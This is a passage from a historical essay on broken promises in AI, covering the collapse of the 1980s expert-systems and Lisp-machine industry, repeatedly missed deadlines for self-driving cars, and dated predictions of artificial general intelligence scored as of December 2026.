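The Texas consortium supported the boldest attempt to fix brittleness, Doug Lenat's Cyc project. Lenat set out to encode everyday knowledge as well as specialist rules, so that a program could use facts such as what a controller is for. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Cyc never reached that point, partly because its builders could not create a single consistent body of knowledge. A private company has since expanded it to 30 million rules.

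### Warnings from inside the field

The 1984 panel on "the dark ages of AI" met while this money was arriving. Drew McDermott described his imagined winter there, and Schank worried about disappointed companies. Schank also said that ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and that he had answered that he could probably do it all in ten years. He hadn't, and he now thought even fifty might not be enough.

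The discussion published by McDermott and colleagues includes an objection to the idea that broken promises would bring on a winter. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, considered four mistaken expectations customers might have: that AI could do almost any task, that their staff could learn to build a system in a day, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never make mistakes. In each case he thought disappointment would leave customers better informed rather than hostile. He argued that someone who hoped for a marvel and got a useful tool would still have the tool, and would probably keep paying for more.

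His argument depended on there being enough useful tools. An audience member asked the panel to name successful expert systems from the previous five years, apart from XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott listed several, but said he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA also expected many failures, but he thought a few important successes would outweigh them and that government funding would continue and probably grow.

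The following March, the magazine Popular Computing published Melanie Mitchell's warning about the press and the people selling AI. She thought the field's goals were valid but distant and that progress would probably be slow. She said real progress might look insignificant beside the promises. This can happen even when people trust what they read, because an audience expecting a thinking machine can believe every word of a report about a modest advance and still find it trivial. Mitchell described aIndependent harm, the loss of trust, by quoting the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum on people who make such promises: "These people are spending the only capital science has to offer: its good name."

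### Why the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines was the first part of the industry to fail. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics and Texas Instruments sold workstations with processors designed for it. The best cost more than $50,000. In June 1988 Horton (1988) reposted to an online newsgroup an engineering newspaper's report that Symbolics had lost money for six quarters in a row. In its 1987 financial year it had lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million. By then, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could also run Lisp. They were slower but cost far less. An AI consultant quoted in the article said that the industry had "vastly underrated" the training its customers needed.

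Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, later gave much the same explanation in a post that the programming blog Lemonodor (2007) quoted. Symbolics believed its own promise for too long and was slow to admit that ordinary workstations kept getting faster and cheaper. Colleagues thought that staff who questioned the company's "dogma" about its special hardware "just didn't get it".

The software companies could have sold their programs for the new, cheap workstations, so those machines don't explain what happened to them. Phillips, who interviewed more than twenty people connected with the industry, found that these companies had hoped to sell shells as finished products. But customers discovered that they had to enter all the knowledge themselves, in a language few of their programmers knew, and connect the result to databases written in other languages. The companies ended up working as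 consultants, which was much less profitable, and very few of the systems that customers built ever went into regular use. Phillips lists a failure to manage the expectations of customers and the press as one cause, but most of the causes she lists concern products that were hard to use.

Federal funding for AI research held up longer than the Lisp machine business. According to the National Research Council's history, total federal funding, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $252 million in 1986, $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. Ohlander's forecast was therefore right for at least four years. Symbolics' losses began around the end of 1986, so a withdrawal of federal research money cannot have started them.

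At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the self-driving land vehicle, and its leaders moved computer research away from machine intelligence and towards high-performance computing. According to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an unsigned web history, DARPA's spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1989 and 1990. If that is right, the cut was proportionally severe but tiny compared with the whole federal budget for AI. DARPA's cuts still hurt the AI companies badly, because government contracts made up so much of their business.

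DARPA changed direction partly out of disappointment that several promised systems had not worked. Haigh also mentions Reagan-era budget cuts. The funding history alone can't show how much each contributed, because a manager who already wanted to spend money on faster computers could use a failed robot vehicle to justify the change.

Haigh's comparison with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, is more helpful. Like expert systems, they began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical, and university-linked start-ups sold them to large companies over roughly the same years. Database companies such as Oracle prospered because customers could use what they bought. This suggests that ambitious promises did not ruin a technology that worked for its buyers. The promises may still have harmed expert systems, because customers who had expected less might have chosen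 easier tasks and been satisfied.

South Korea also fits the cry-wolf account poorly. Publications and funding there rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while interest in Britain and the United States collapsed. The early promises about expert systems were known in Korea too, so their failure cannot by itself explain how funders behaved. Korean agencies may have had different aims or spent less on the products that failed.

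On this evidence, broken promises made the slump worse but probably did not start it. A company that can't get a shell to work will stop buying shells whether or not it distrusts the salesman. McDermott's more hopeful prediction also came partly true. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, and DEC had kept XCON even though most other projects failed.

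### A name to avoid

The credibility discount is easier to see in the declining use of the term "AI." Senator describes a period, much like the end of Drew McDermott's imagined winter, when researchers avoided the term in proposals and wrote about decision support or optimization instead. By 2010, references to artificial intelligence in Google's collection of scanned books had fallen to less than a third of their late-1980s peak. Researchers would not have hidden the label from funders unless they thought it counted against them, even when their own work had nothing to do with expert systems.

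The slump became a standard warning for later generations. Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, asked whether another winter was coming and answered, "Not if we take action now." The AI researcher Eric Jang posted *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) because he thought much of the 1984 transcript could have been written in his own time. Senator concludes that researchers should be careful about their claims, and he applies this lesson to language models. He allows that the present boom could instead end as the internet's did, with the technology meeting or exceeding expectations. The analogy is weakest on upkeep, because DEC's staff had to write and revise XCON's rules by hand, whereas a language model learns from text. The upkeep that most buyers of expert systems could not manage is therefore not directly comparable.

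Many of the methods survived inside other products. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their software. Founders of Trilogy learned from XCON and sold programs that configured complicated orders. AI research's ways of organising knowledge influenced object-oriented programming, now a common way to structure software. Lisp's automatic memory management reappeared in Java. Neural networks, which the leading AI textbooks of the time ignored or dismissed, developed under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

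This renaming distorted the field's record. Participants told Phillips that once a program succeeded, people stopped calling it AI, which is where her title comes from. Failed programs were still called AI, so anyone who judged the field by what kept that label would have underestimated how much of its research had succeeded. Even the cancelled land vehicle had lasting results, because research that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

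## Self-driving cars that came years late

The companies that promised self-driving cars had better grounds for confidence than the makers of the Georgetown translator, who had prepared the sentences it worked on, or the planners of the 1980s, who promised machines that nobody knew how to build. Prototype cars drove on public roads and handled most situations there, so the companies assumed that the product was nearly finished.

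In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, rode in one of its self-driving cars with the governor of California, who then signed a law on testing and operating them. Chea (2012) reported in *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* that, by Google's count, its dozen cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident. They had recently gone about 50,000 miles without a human having to step in for safety reasons. Brin said this was "not good enough", according to the Mountain View Voice (2012), and the software still made the driver take over in construction zones. But he also said people could "count on one hand" the years until they could experience the technology.

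### Why rare situations take longest

A good prototype can be far from a product. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,110 kinds of situation can make a car's software fail, and that engineers test it for 300,000 miles, Google's total in 2012.

| Kind of situation | Number of kinds | How often the car meets each one | Kinds met in 300,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | Every 10,000 miles | 10 |
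| Uncommon | 100 | Every million miles | About 26 |
| Rare | 1,000 | Every 100 million miles | About 3 |

The car fails about once every 900 miles at first, so a passenger on a 20-mile demonstration drive has a 98 per cent chance of not seeing a failure. The engineers then encounter each common problem about 30 times. A given uncommon problem should come up only 0.3 times on average, so they have a 26 per cent chance of encountering it.

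If the engineers fix every problem they meet, the car will fail about once every 12,000 miles, roughly a year's driving for an American. Failures have fallen by 92 per cent, yet the software still cannot handle 1,071 of the 1,110 kinds of situation. To have an even chance of meeting any particular rare one, the engineers would have to drive about 70 million miles. Real engineers may progress faster, because they can also simulate situations they think of, and one fix may cover many kinds. The early rate of improvement is still a poor estimate of the later rate, because engineers fix the common problems first.

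Showing that the car is safe takes even more driving. In 2012 about one person died on American roads for every 90 million miles driven. If a car causes *r* deaths per mile, its chance of covering *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* reaches 3. A company would therefore need to drive some 270 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were no deadlier than average. That is 900 times as far as Google's cars had driven. Minor crashes are much more frequent, so a company can compare its rate of those with the average sooner.

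Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has scored such promises since 2018, describes one of these rare situations in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). A delivery lorry had parked outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty car from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in its way each time. He thinks the car had not detected the worker behind the load, and that a remote employee finally turned it round.

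Many cars can also encounter the same rare situation at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. This procedure had worked in smaller outages. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests piled up until stationary cars blocked junctions.

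### The dates and what existed when they came

The two reporters at the 2012 event recorded different promises. In the Mountain View Voice, Brin said the public would have to wait about five years for self-driving cars. In Chea's report, he predicted that they would be commercially available within a decade. He narrowly missed the five-year prediction, because Waymo began carrying selected "early riders" near Phoenix without a test driver in March 2018 (Fortune, 2018). If a taxi ride counts as commercial availability, he beat the ten-year prediction, because Waymo was offering its riders fully driverless trips by 2020 (Waymo, 2020).

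Carmakers followed with their own dates. Nissan (2013) promised "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020". Ford announced its "intent" to have a level 4 car in commercial operation in 2021, in a press release reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). A level 4 car drives itself within set areas and conditions and never needs a person to take over. Ford later dropped the hedge, writing on its website that it "will have" such a vehicle by 2021.

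General Motors, by contrast, told investors in November 2017 that it would be ready for large-scale service in 2019 if it kept to "our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. The arithmetic of rare situations gives a reason to doubt that GM could keep up that rate. In a later presentation, GM (2019) said only that it hoped to begin service that year. Dan Ammann, the GM president who made the 2017 forecast, had a strong reason to be bold in front of investors. He told them that one self-driving car might eventually earn several hundred thousand dollars over its life, against an average of $30,000 from an ordinary vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017).

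In *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (Waymo, 2018), Waymo said it would add as many as 20,000 Jaguars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) gave a more exact schedule, with all 20,000 coming in the first two years of production. Two months later FCA US (2018), the maker of Chrysler cars, announced that up to 62,000 more minivans would join Waymo's fleet, starting late that year. Both figures were maximums, and the minivan order had no completion date.

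| Promise | Due | What existed then |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo test rides near Phoenix, with a test driver at the wheel |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive; Tesla sold driver assistance that needed constant attention |
| Ammann, 2017: GM will be ready for large-scale driverless service in complex cities | 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise was testing with safety drivers and had postponed its launch |
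| Nissan, 2013: several models with Autonomous Drive | 2020 | Driver assistance for motorways, with the driver watching the road |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| Ford, 2016: a high-volume car without steering wheel or pedals, in commercial service | 2021 | A few test cars carrying passengers in Miami, with safety drivers |
| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018: up to 20,000 cars | Early 2020s | Far fewer; Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
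| Waymo and FCA, 2018: up to 62,000 minivans | No date | Waymo retired its minivans in 2023, far short of that number |
| Musk, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Musk had cut the target to about 60 by November |

Musk set new dates more often than anyone else. In 2013 he expected cars to drive 90 per cent of miles by themselves within three years, and in 2015 he said complete autonomy was about two years away. He promised the coast-to-coast drive in the same week that Tesla released a staged video of a car driving itself. For most of a decade his target stayed one to three years ahead, even though each missed date was a reason to allow more time. Nissan's wording is harder to judge because its press release described both staying in lane and changing lanes on a highway, which its cars could roughly do by 2020, and "true independence" for people with disabilities, which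 they could not provide.

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his strict standard none has come true. If the executives had merely been uncertain, some of the events should have come early, so the errors suggest a shared bias. But the eighteen errors aren't independent evidence of that bias, because all the predictions concerned one technology and the executives were watching one another.

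### From late cars to doubts about AI

By 2019 self-driving cars had become an example of AI's failure to deliver. In an article that UNU-MERIT, a research institute in the Netherlands, republished from The Conversation, the author argued that AI innovation was overwhelmingly in visual systems for driverless cars. Technical limits would probably keep those cars off the roads "for a long time", the author wrote. The author also cited evidence unrelated to any promise, such as diminishing returns from machine learning and weak productivity growth, and gave a version of the cry-wolf account, warning that hype could turn people against AI research and hasten another AI winter.

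The forecast about the cars was half right. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver by mid-2020, but most people still had no such service near them six years later. The broader argument about AI depended on treating driverless cars as AI's main application, but the next big advance came from language models.

Cross made a more careful case in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, written for The Economist in 2020. He reported that researchers had begun to wonder whether AI had "hit a wall", and his leading examples were delayed cars and the continuing shortage of radiologists, whom AI was meant to replace. Self-driving cars, he wrote, "may never arrive at all". His technical explanation, that machine-learning systems did well on narrow tasks but could go badly wrong when they encountered something unexpected, is a fair account of why the cars were late.

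Cross then applied the same reasoning to chatbots. He thought their shallow understanding would limit how useful they could become. But a car has to handle nearly every situation correctly the first time, at speed, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a draft can read it and correct it. An error rate that keeps a car off the road may be tolerable in a chatbot, so the delay to self-driving cars was weak evidence about chatbots. Cross did allow that a further breakthrough could lift these limits, and he thought a full AI winter unlikely.

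Some later commentary relied more directly on the cars' troubles. After California suspended Cruise's driverless service in 2023, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated". It quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, perhaps a winter for the whole technology industry, might be just around the corner, but almost three years later neither has come.

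### Scoring the sceptic

Brooks invited this kind of check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He thinks they have held up "pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall.

Most of Brooks's dates mean "no earlier than", so a prediction fails only if the event comes early and succeeds even if it never comes. Lateness alone could prove the executives wrong. Only one of Brooks's dated predictions about cars has a latest year. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now considers that hope "in grave danger".

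His hardest case is a driverless taxi service in a major American city that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like. In 2018 he predicted that no such service would exist before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category is for achievements that look like the predicted event but are not what people had promised. He put Waymo's service there because its cars don't always stop where the passenger wants and need people to help them.

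Waymo's remote staff look at pictures from a car's cameras and tell it, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, but they do not steer. Gig workers also shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks argues that level 4 was supposed to mean a car without such help, and that the help matters commercially because the savings were meant to come from removing human labour. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels, does not count remote advice as driving, so a car can receive it and remain at level 4.

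How much human help the cars need matters more than what they are called. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. This count may leave out advice given to moving cars. Even so, one stop every 206 miles is a small fraction of the work of a human taxi driver, who drives every mile.

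Brooks himself later relaxed the rule in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), where he let remotely assisted taxis count as driverless when judging another prediction, that 50 of the 100 biggest American cities would not have driverless services before 2028. This made the prediction less likely to come true, but it very probably still will. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, only the complaint about drop-off points could keep it from being wrong. By that rule, Ammann's date of 2019 for driverless taxis in a difficult city was about five years too early, while Brooks's was at least eight years too late. Brooks was far closer than the companies on how quickly the service would spread across the country.

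He was also wrong about Tesla over a much shorter period. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla taxis without a steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment", but Tesla put some into service in Austin that September. He is generous in grading himself on AI. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a success, even though they are a form of deep learning, which is training large neural networks with many layers.

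### The service in late 2026

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's report on data from the state's regulator. That was a record and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Even so, Waymo completed slightly fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. It had stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents and began to return only at the end of July. Counting any contact, however minor, it reported 6.0 collisions per million miles. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures.

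Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing new areas, but the data don't show which. Empty miles bring in no money, and the cars need remote help on them as often as on miles with passengers. In 2023 Brooks called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*, and that forecast is still unresolved.

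Waymo was serving five American cities at the end of 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026. Brooks, who rarely gives companies the benefit of the doubt, expected it to succeed because it had kept its recent promises.

Tesla is further behind, but it now runs a driverless service. It started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be driving unsupervised (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By November Tesla was running cars without supervisors in several cities in Texas and Florida, though its cars around San Francisco still carried them. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles; Waymo's had driven more than 200 million. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make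 clear whether its total included supervised driving. It probably did, since the unsupervised total was only about 3.3 million in October.

Tesla has said that customers may receive the Cybercab, its two-door car without a steering wheel or pedals, by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that buyers would not be able to use it.

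### A wrong date or a wrong direction

The companies got the date wrong, and some were also wrong about who would own the cars. Brin, Ford and GM were right that cars would carry passengers through cities without drivers. But Nissan and Musk also expected people to own such cars, and Brooks recalls that the original idea was a family car that nobody had to drive. Today the public can use driverless cars only as taxis, in selected cities, run by companies that pay for remote staff and cleaners.

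As with Simon and Newell's chess prediction, the missed dates did not show that driverless taxis would never come. A company's withdrawal does not show that the predicted direction was wrong, either. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and GM closed the robotaxi business the following year. By then Cruise had driven more than 5 million driverless miles. S&P Global reported that GM cited the time and expense of expanding in a competitive market.

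Waymo's promise of a million trips a day shows how far off the timing of a forecast can be. In September 2026, its daily rides in California were about 5 per cent of that number. If they kept growing by half every year, California alone would reach a million a day in a little over seven years, more than a decade after Jaguar expected to finish building the cars.

### Did the public lose trust when the dates slipped?

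AAA, the American motoring association, has asked drivers almost every year whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In late 2017, 63 per cent said yes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and days later a Tesla driver died in California while using driver assistance. When AAA asked again in April, 73 per cent said yes. The only important promise that fell due between the two surveys was Musk's coast-to-coast drive, so the deaths are more likely than missed promises to have caused the increase.

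GM, Nissan, Ford and Musk had promised self-driving cars by dates that fell between 2019 and the end of 2021. The share of drivers who were afraid of the cars fell from 71 per cent early in 2019 to 54 per cent in 2021, and was 55 per cent in 2022. If a cry-wolf effect worked on fear, that share should have risen as the dates passed. Still, few drivers had become confident, since only 14 per cent in the 2021 survey said they would trust the car and 32 per cent were unsure.

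Crashes do not explain every change either. Fear jumped to 68 per cent at the start of 2023, which AAA linked to publicised crashes by drivers who relied too much on their cars' assistance features. It was 66 per cent after the far more shocking Cruise accident that October, and had dropped to 61 per cent by early 2025, as Waymo expanded. The figure had fallen 15 points during 2017 without any obvious cause, so some of these changes may be noise.

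The Pew Research Center found that 56 per cent of American adults would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle in 2017, and 63 per cent in 2021. The 2018 deaths and nearly all the missed dates fell between the two surveys, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed to the rise. Both organisations also asked about riding in the cars, not about believing the companies, and someone who had stopped believing Musk's dates could still have been happy to ride.

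## Announced dates for artificial general intelligence

Anyone could see that Musk and GM had missed their dates for driverless taxis, because it is obvious whether a taxi has a driver. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to recognise, because boosters rarely explain what would count as its arrival. People can therefore disagree about whether a promise of AGI has been kept, has been broken or is still pending.

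Listeners may have heard different versions of the promise. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by 2027 at the latest. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) reported that he had said AI was already "smarter than any individual human".

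### One claim under three definitions

Suppose someone repeated NDTV's version in December 2026 and concluded that AGI exists. Whether that is true depends on the definition.

Musk defined AGI in April 2024 as AI "smarter than the smartest human", according to Futurism's *Smarter Than Elon*. This definition can't settle the argument because it doesn't specify whether AI must beat the smartest human at everything or only at something difficult. A listener could accept the claim because an OpenAI model has disproved the 1946 geometry conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle, or reject it for the reasons Marcus (2026) gave in September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*: AI models still make things up, and they struggle to write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

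McKay's *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI* quotes OpenAI's full definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". The geometry result is weak evidence that AI meets this definition, since few people earn a living by proving theorems. The claim is probably false even if "work" means only work on a computer. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was still predicting when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If AI has not reached that point in programming, one of its strongest fields, it is unlikely to have passed it in most others. But OpenAI does not specify how to measure "most", so a booster could count tasks while a critic counts wages.

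The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. An AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The claim fails under this definition because good professionals still do better in at least one of these occupations.

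### Elon Musk's moving date

In 2020 Musk told the New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. AGIRecord, a website that collects such forecasts, lists this one as incorrect. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that in an April 2024 interview Musk expected AI smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". He also said "within two years", which would have meant by April 2026.

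Although the goal is vague, these forecasts can be checked against Musk's own later statements. In January 2026 he still described AI smarter than any human as something to come, so by his own account it had not arrived in 2025.

In August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. A month later he gave the end of 2027 or 2028 for all fields, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026). Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet on both the 2024 forecast and the August one and got no reply. He thinks Musk merely pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. This is a little unfair, because the August forecast leaves out physical work and requires superhuman ability at all digital work. But the goal was almost 21 months away in April 2024 and still 16 months away in August 2026, more than two years later.

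A forecaster can postpone a date repeatedly and still be reasonable. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any month, the expected wait would stay the same until it arrived. But Musk based his 2024 forecast on AI computing hardware growing at least tenfold a year, and if such growth brings AI closer to a fixed goal, the expected wait should get shorter.

Musk also benefits from predicting early dates for AGI. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) observes that the prospect of AGI helps attract investment. According to the article, he told staff at his AI company, xAI, that it might achieve AGI in 2026 and was raising $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

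### What Altman said about 2025

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chose his words more carefully. In *Reflections* (January 2025), he wrote that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In the next sentence he wrote that 2025 "may" be the year when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) first "join the workforce" and make a real difference to what companies produce.

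TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) took this as a promise of AGI in 2025. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* said AGI would not necessarily come that year. BGR was right, since Altman gave a date only for AI agents. But OpenAI employees were posting teasers that some fans took as hints that AGI had arrived. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had told fans to lower their expectations.

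Nobody can test whether OpenAI knew how to build AGI until somebody builds it. Altman's sentence about agents has a deadline, but he wrote "may", so it could not strictly be proven wrong. Many readers would still have read it as a forecast, which came true mainly in programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

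Other professions had changed much less. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported that lawyers and accountants were trying AI on particular tasks, such as reviewing documents, with marginal productivity gains. In the last quarter of 2025, profit margins rose by more than 20 per cent at the biggest technology companies and barely moved in a broader index. Margins are a poor measure of output, because a firm can pass its savings on to customers, but these figures don't suggest that agents had transformed ordinary companies. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had been expecting AGI.

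### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Dario Amodei's forecast about programming was easier to check because it had a number and a short deadline. In March 2025, he said he thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

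That autumn he told an interviewer that the first prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). It estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. The company's total might be closer to 90 per cent if single-use scripts were also counted.

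Fortune (2026) judged in January that Amodei's forecast had largely come true at Anthropic, but that AI was writing only about 20 to 40 per cent of the code at most other businesses. Amodei therefore missed his date for code in general and was some months late at his own company. AI now writes most of the code at the other leading laboratories too. Fortune also misstated the deadline as six to nine months, an error in Amodei's favour.

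A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean an equally large gain in productivity. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week, and AI then adds 9,000 lines of scripts and web pages, most of which nobody would previously have bothered to write. AI is writing 90 per cent of the code, yet the team may be getting only slightly more useful work done. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90 per cent of the code would be less than twice as productive as before. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies about twice as fast.

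Amodei later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for the overall trend, which he was describing, but almost any miss on a six-month forecast would fall within it.

### The scores in December 2026

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That puts his deadline between February and August 2027. The headline on Angelo's article changed "most" of the tasks to "all white-collar work", so anyone who read only the headline will judge him against a stronger claim than the one he made.

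| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020: AI "vastly smarter than humans" | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | No date | Untestable until someone builds it |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Met in a narrower setting, mainly programming |
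| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Missed for code in general; largely met at Anthropic, some months late |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not met in general, though he said only "may" |
| Amodei, March 2025: models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners, able to do any remote job | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
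| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Not yet due |
| Suleyman, February 2026: AI fully automates most professional tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Musk, August 2026: AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

The dates that were clearly wrong were all too early. Commercial interest is an obvious explanation, but AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that many people in the field sincerely believe such forecasts. They have seen neural networks succeed where sceptics expected them to fail. Many have also worked on products such as online advertising, where mistakes do little harm, so they have less experience of the slow work of turning a good prototype into a reliable product.

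Amodei put his confidence in his forecast of Nobel-level models at 70 to 80 per cent. He also said that the technology might stop improving within months and that people would then laugh at him for ten years. Even if the forecast fails, he will have warned his listeners that it might, which Musk seldom does.

### Forecasters with less to sell

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) and a panel of AI experts when AGI, as the institute defines it, would arrive. The experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The expert panel includes industry leaders, so it is not entirely disinterested, but most of its members have no product that depends on an early date.

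The panel's 2050 and Musk's 2027 are dates for different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that Musk is wrong by 23 years. The panel was estimating when AI would beat very good professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. The question was also about when more than half the panel would agree that this had happened, which could be some time after the event.

The 2050 date is also conditional. It assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. AGI therefore has about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, so the typical expert does not rule out an early arrival. AGI becomes more likely than not when the conditional probability reaches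 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, which happens around 2057. These calculations are rough, because they treat the medians of many answers as one person's forecast.

Other groups base their forecasts on different assumptions. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gave a median of 2039 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Although superintelligence is a harder goal than AGI, Sentinel's date is 11 years earlier than the experts' date for AGI, partly because Sentinel assumed that no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown would occur. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

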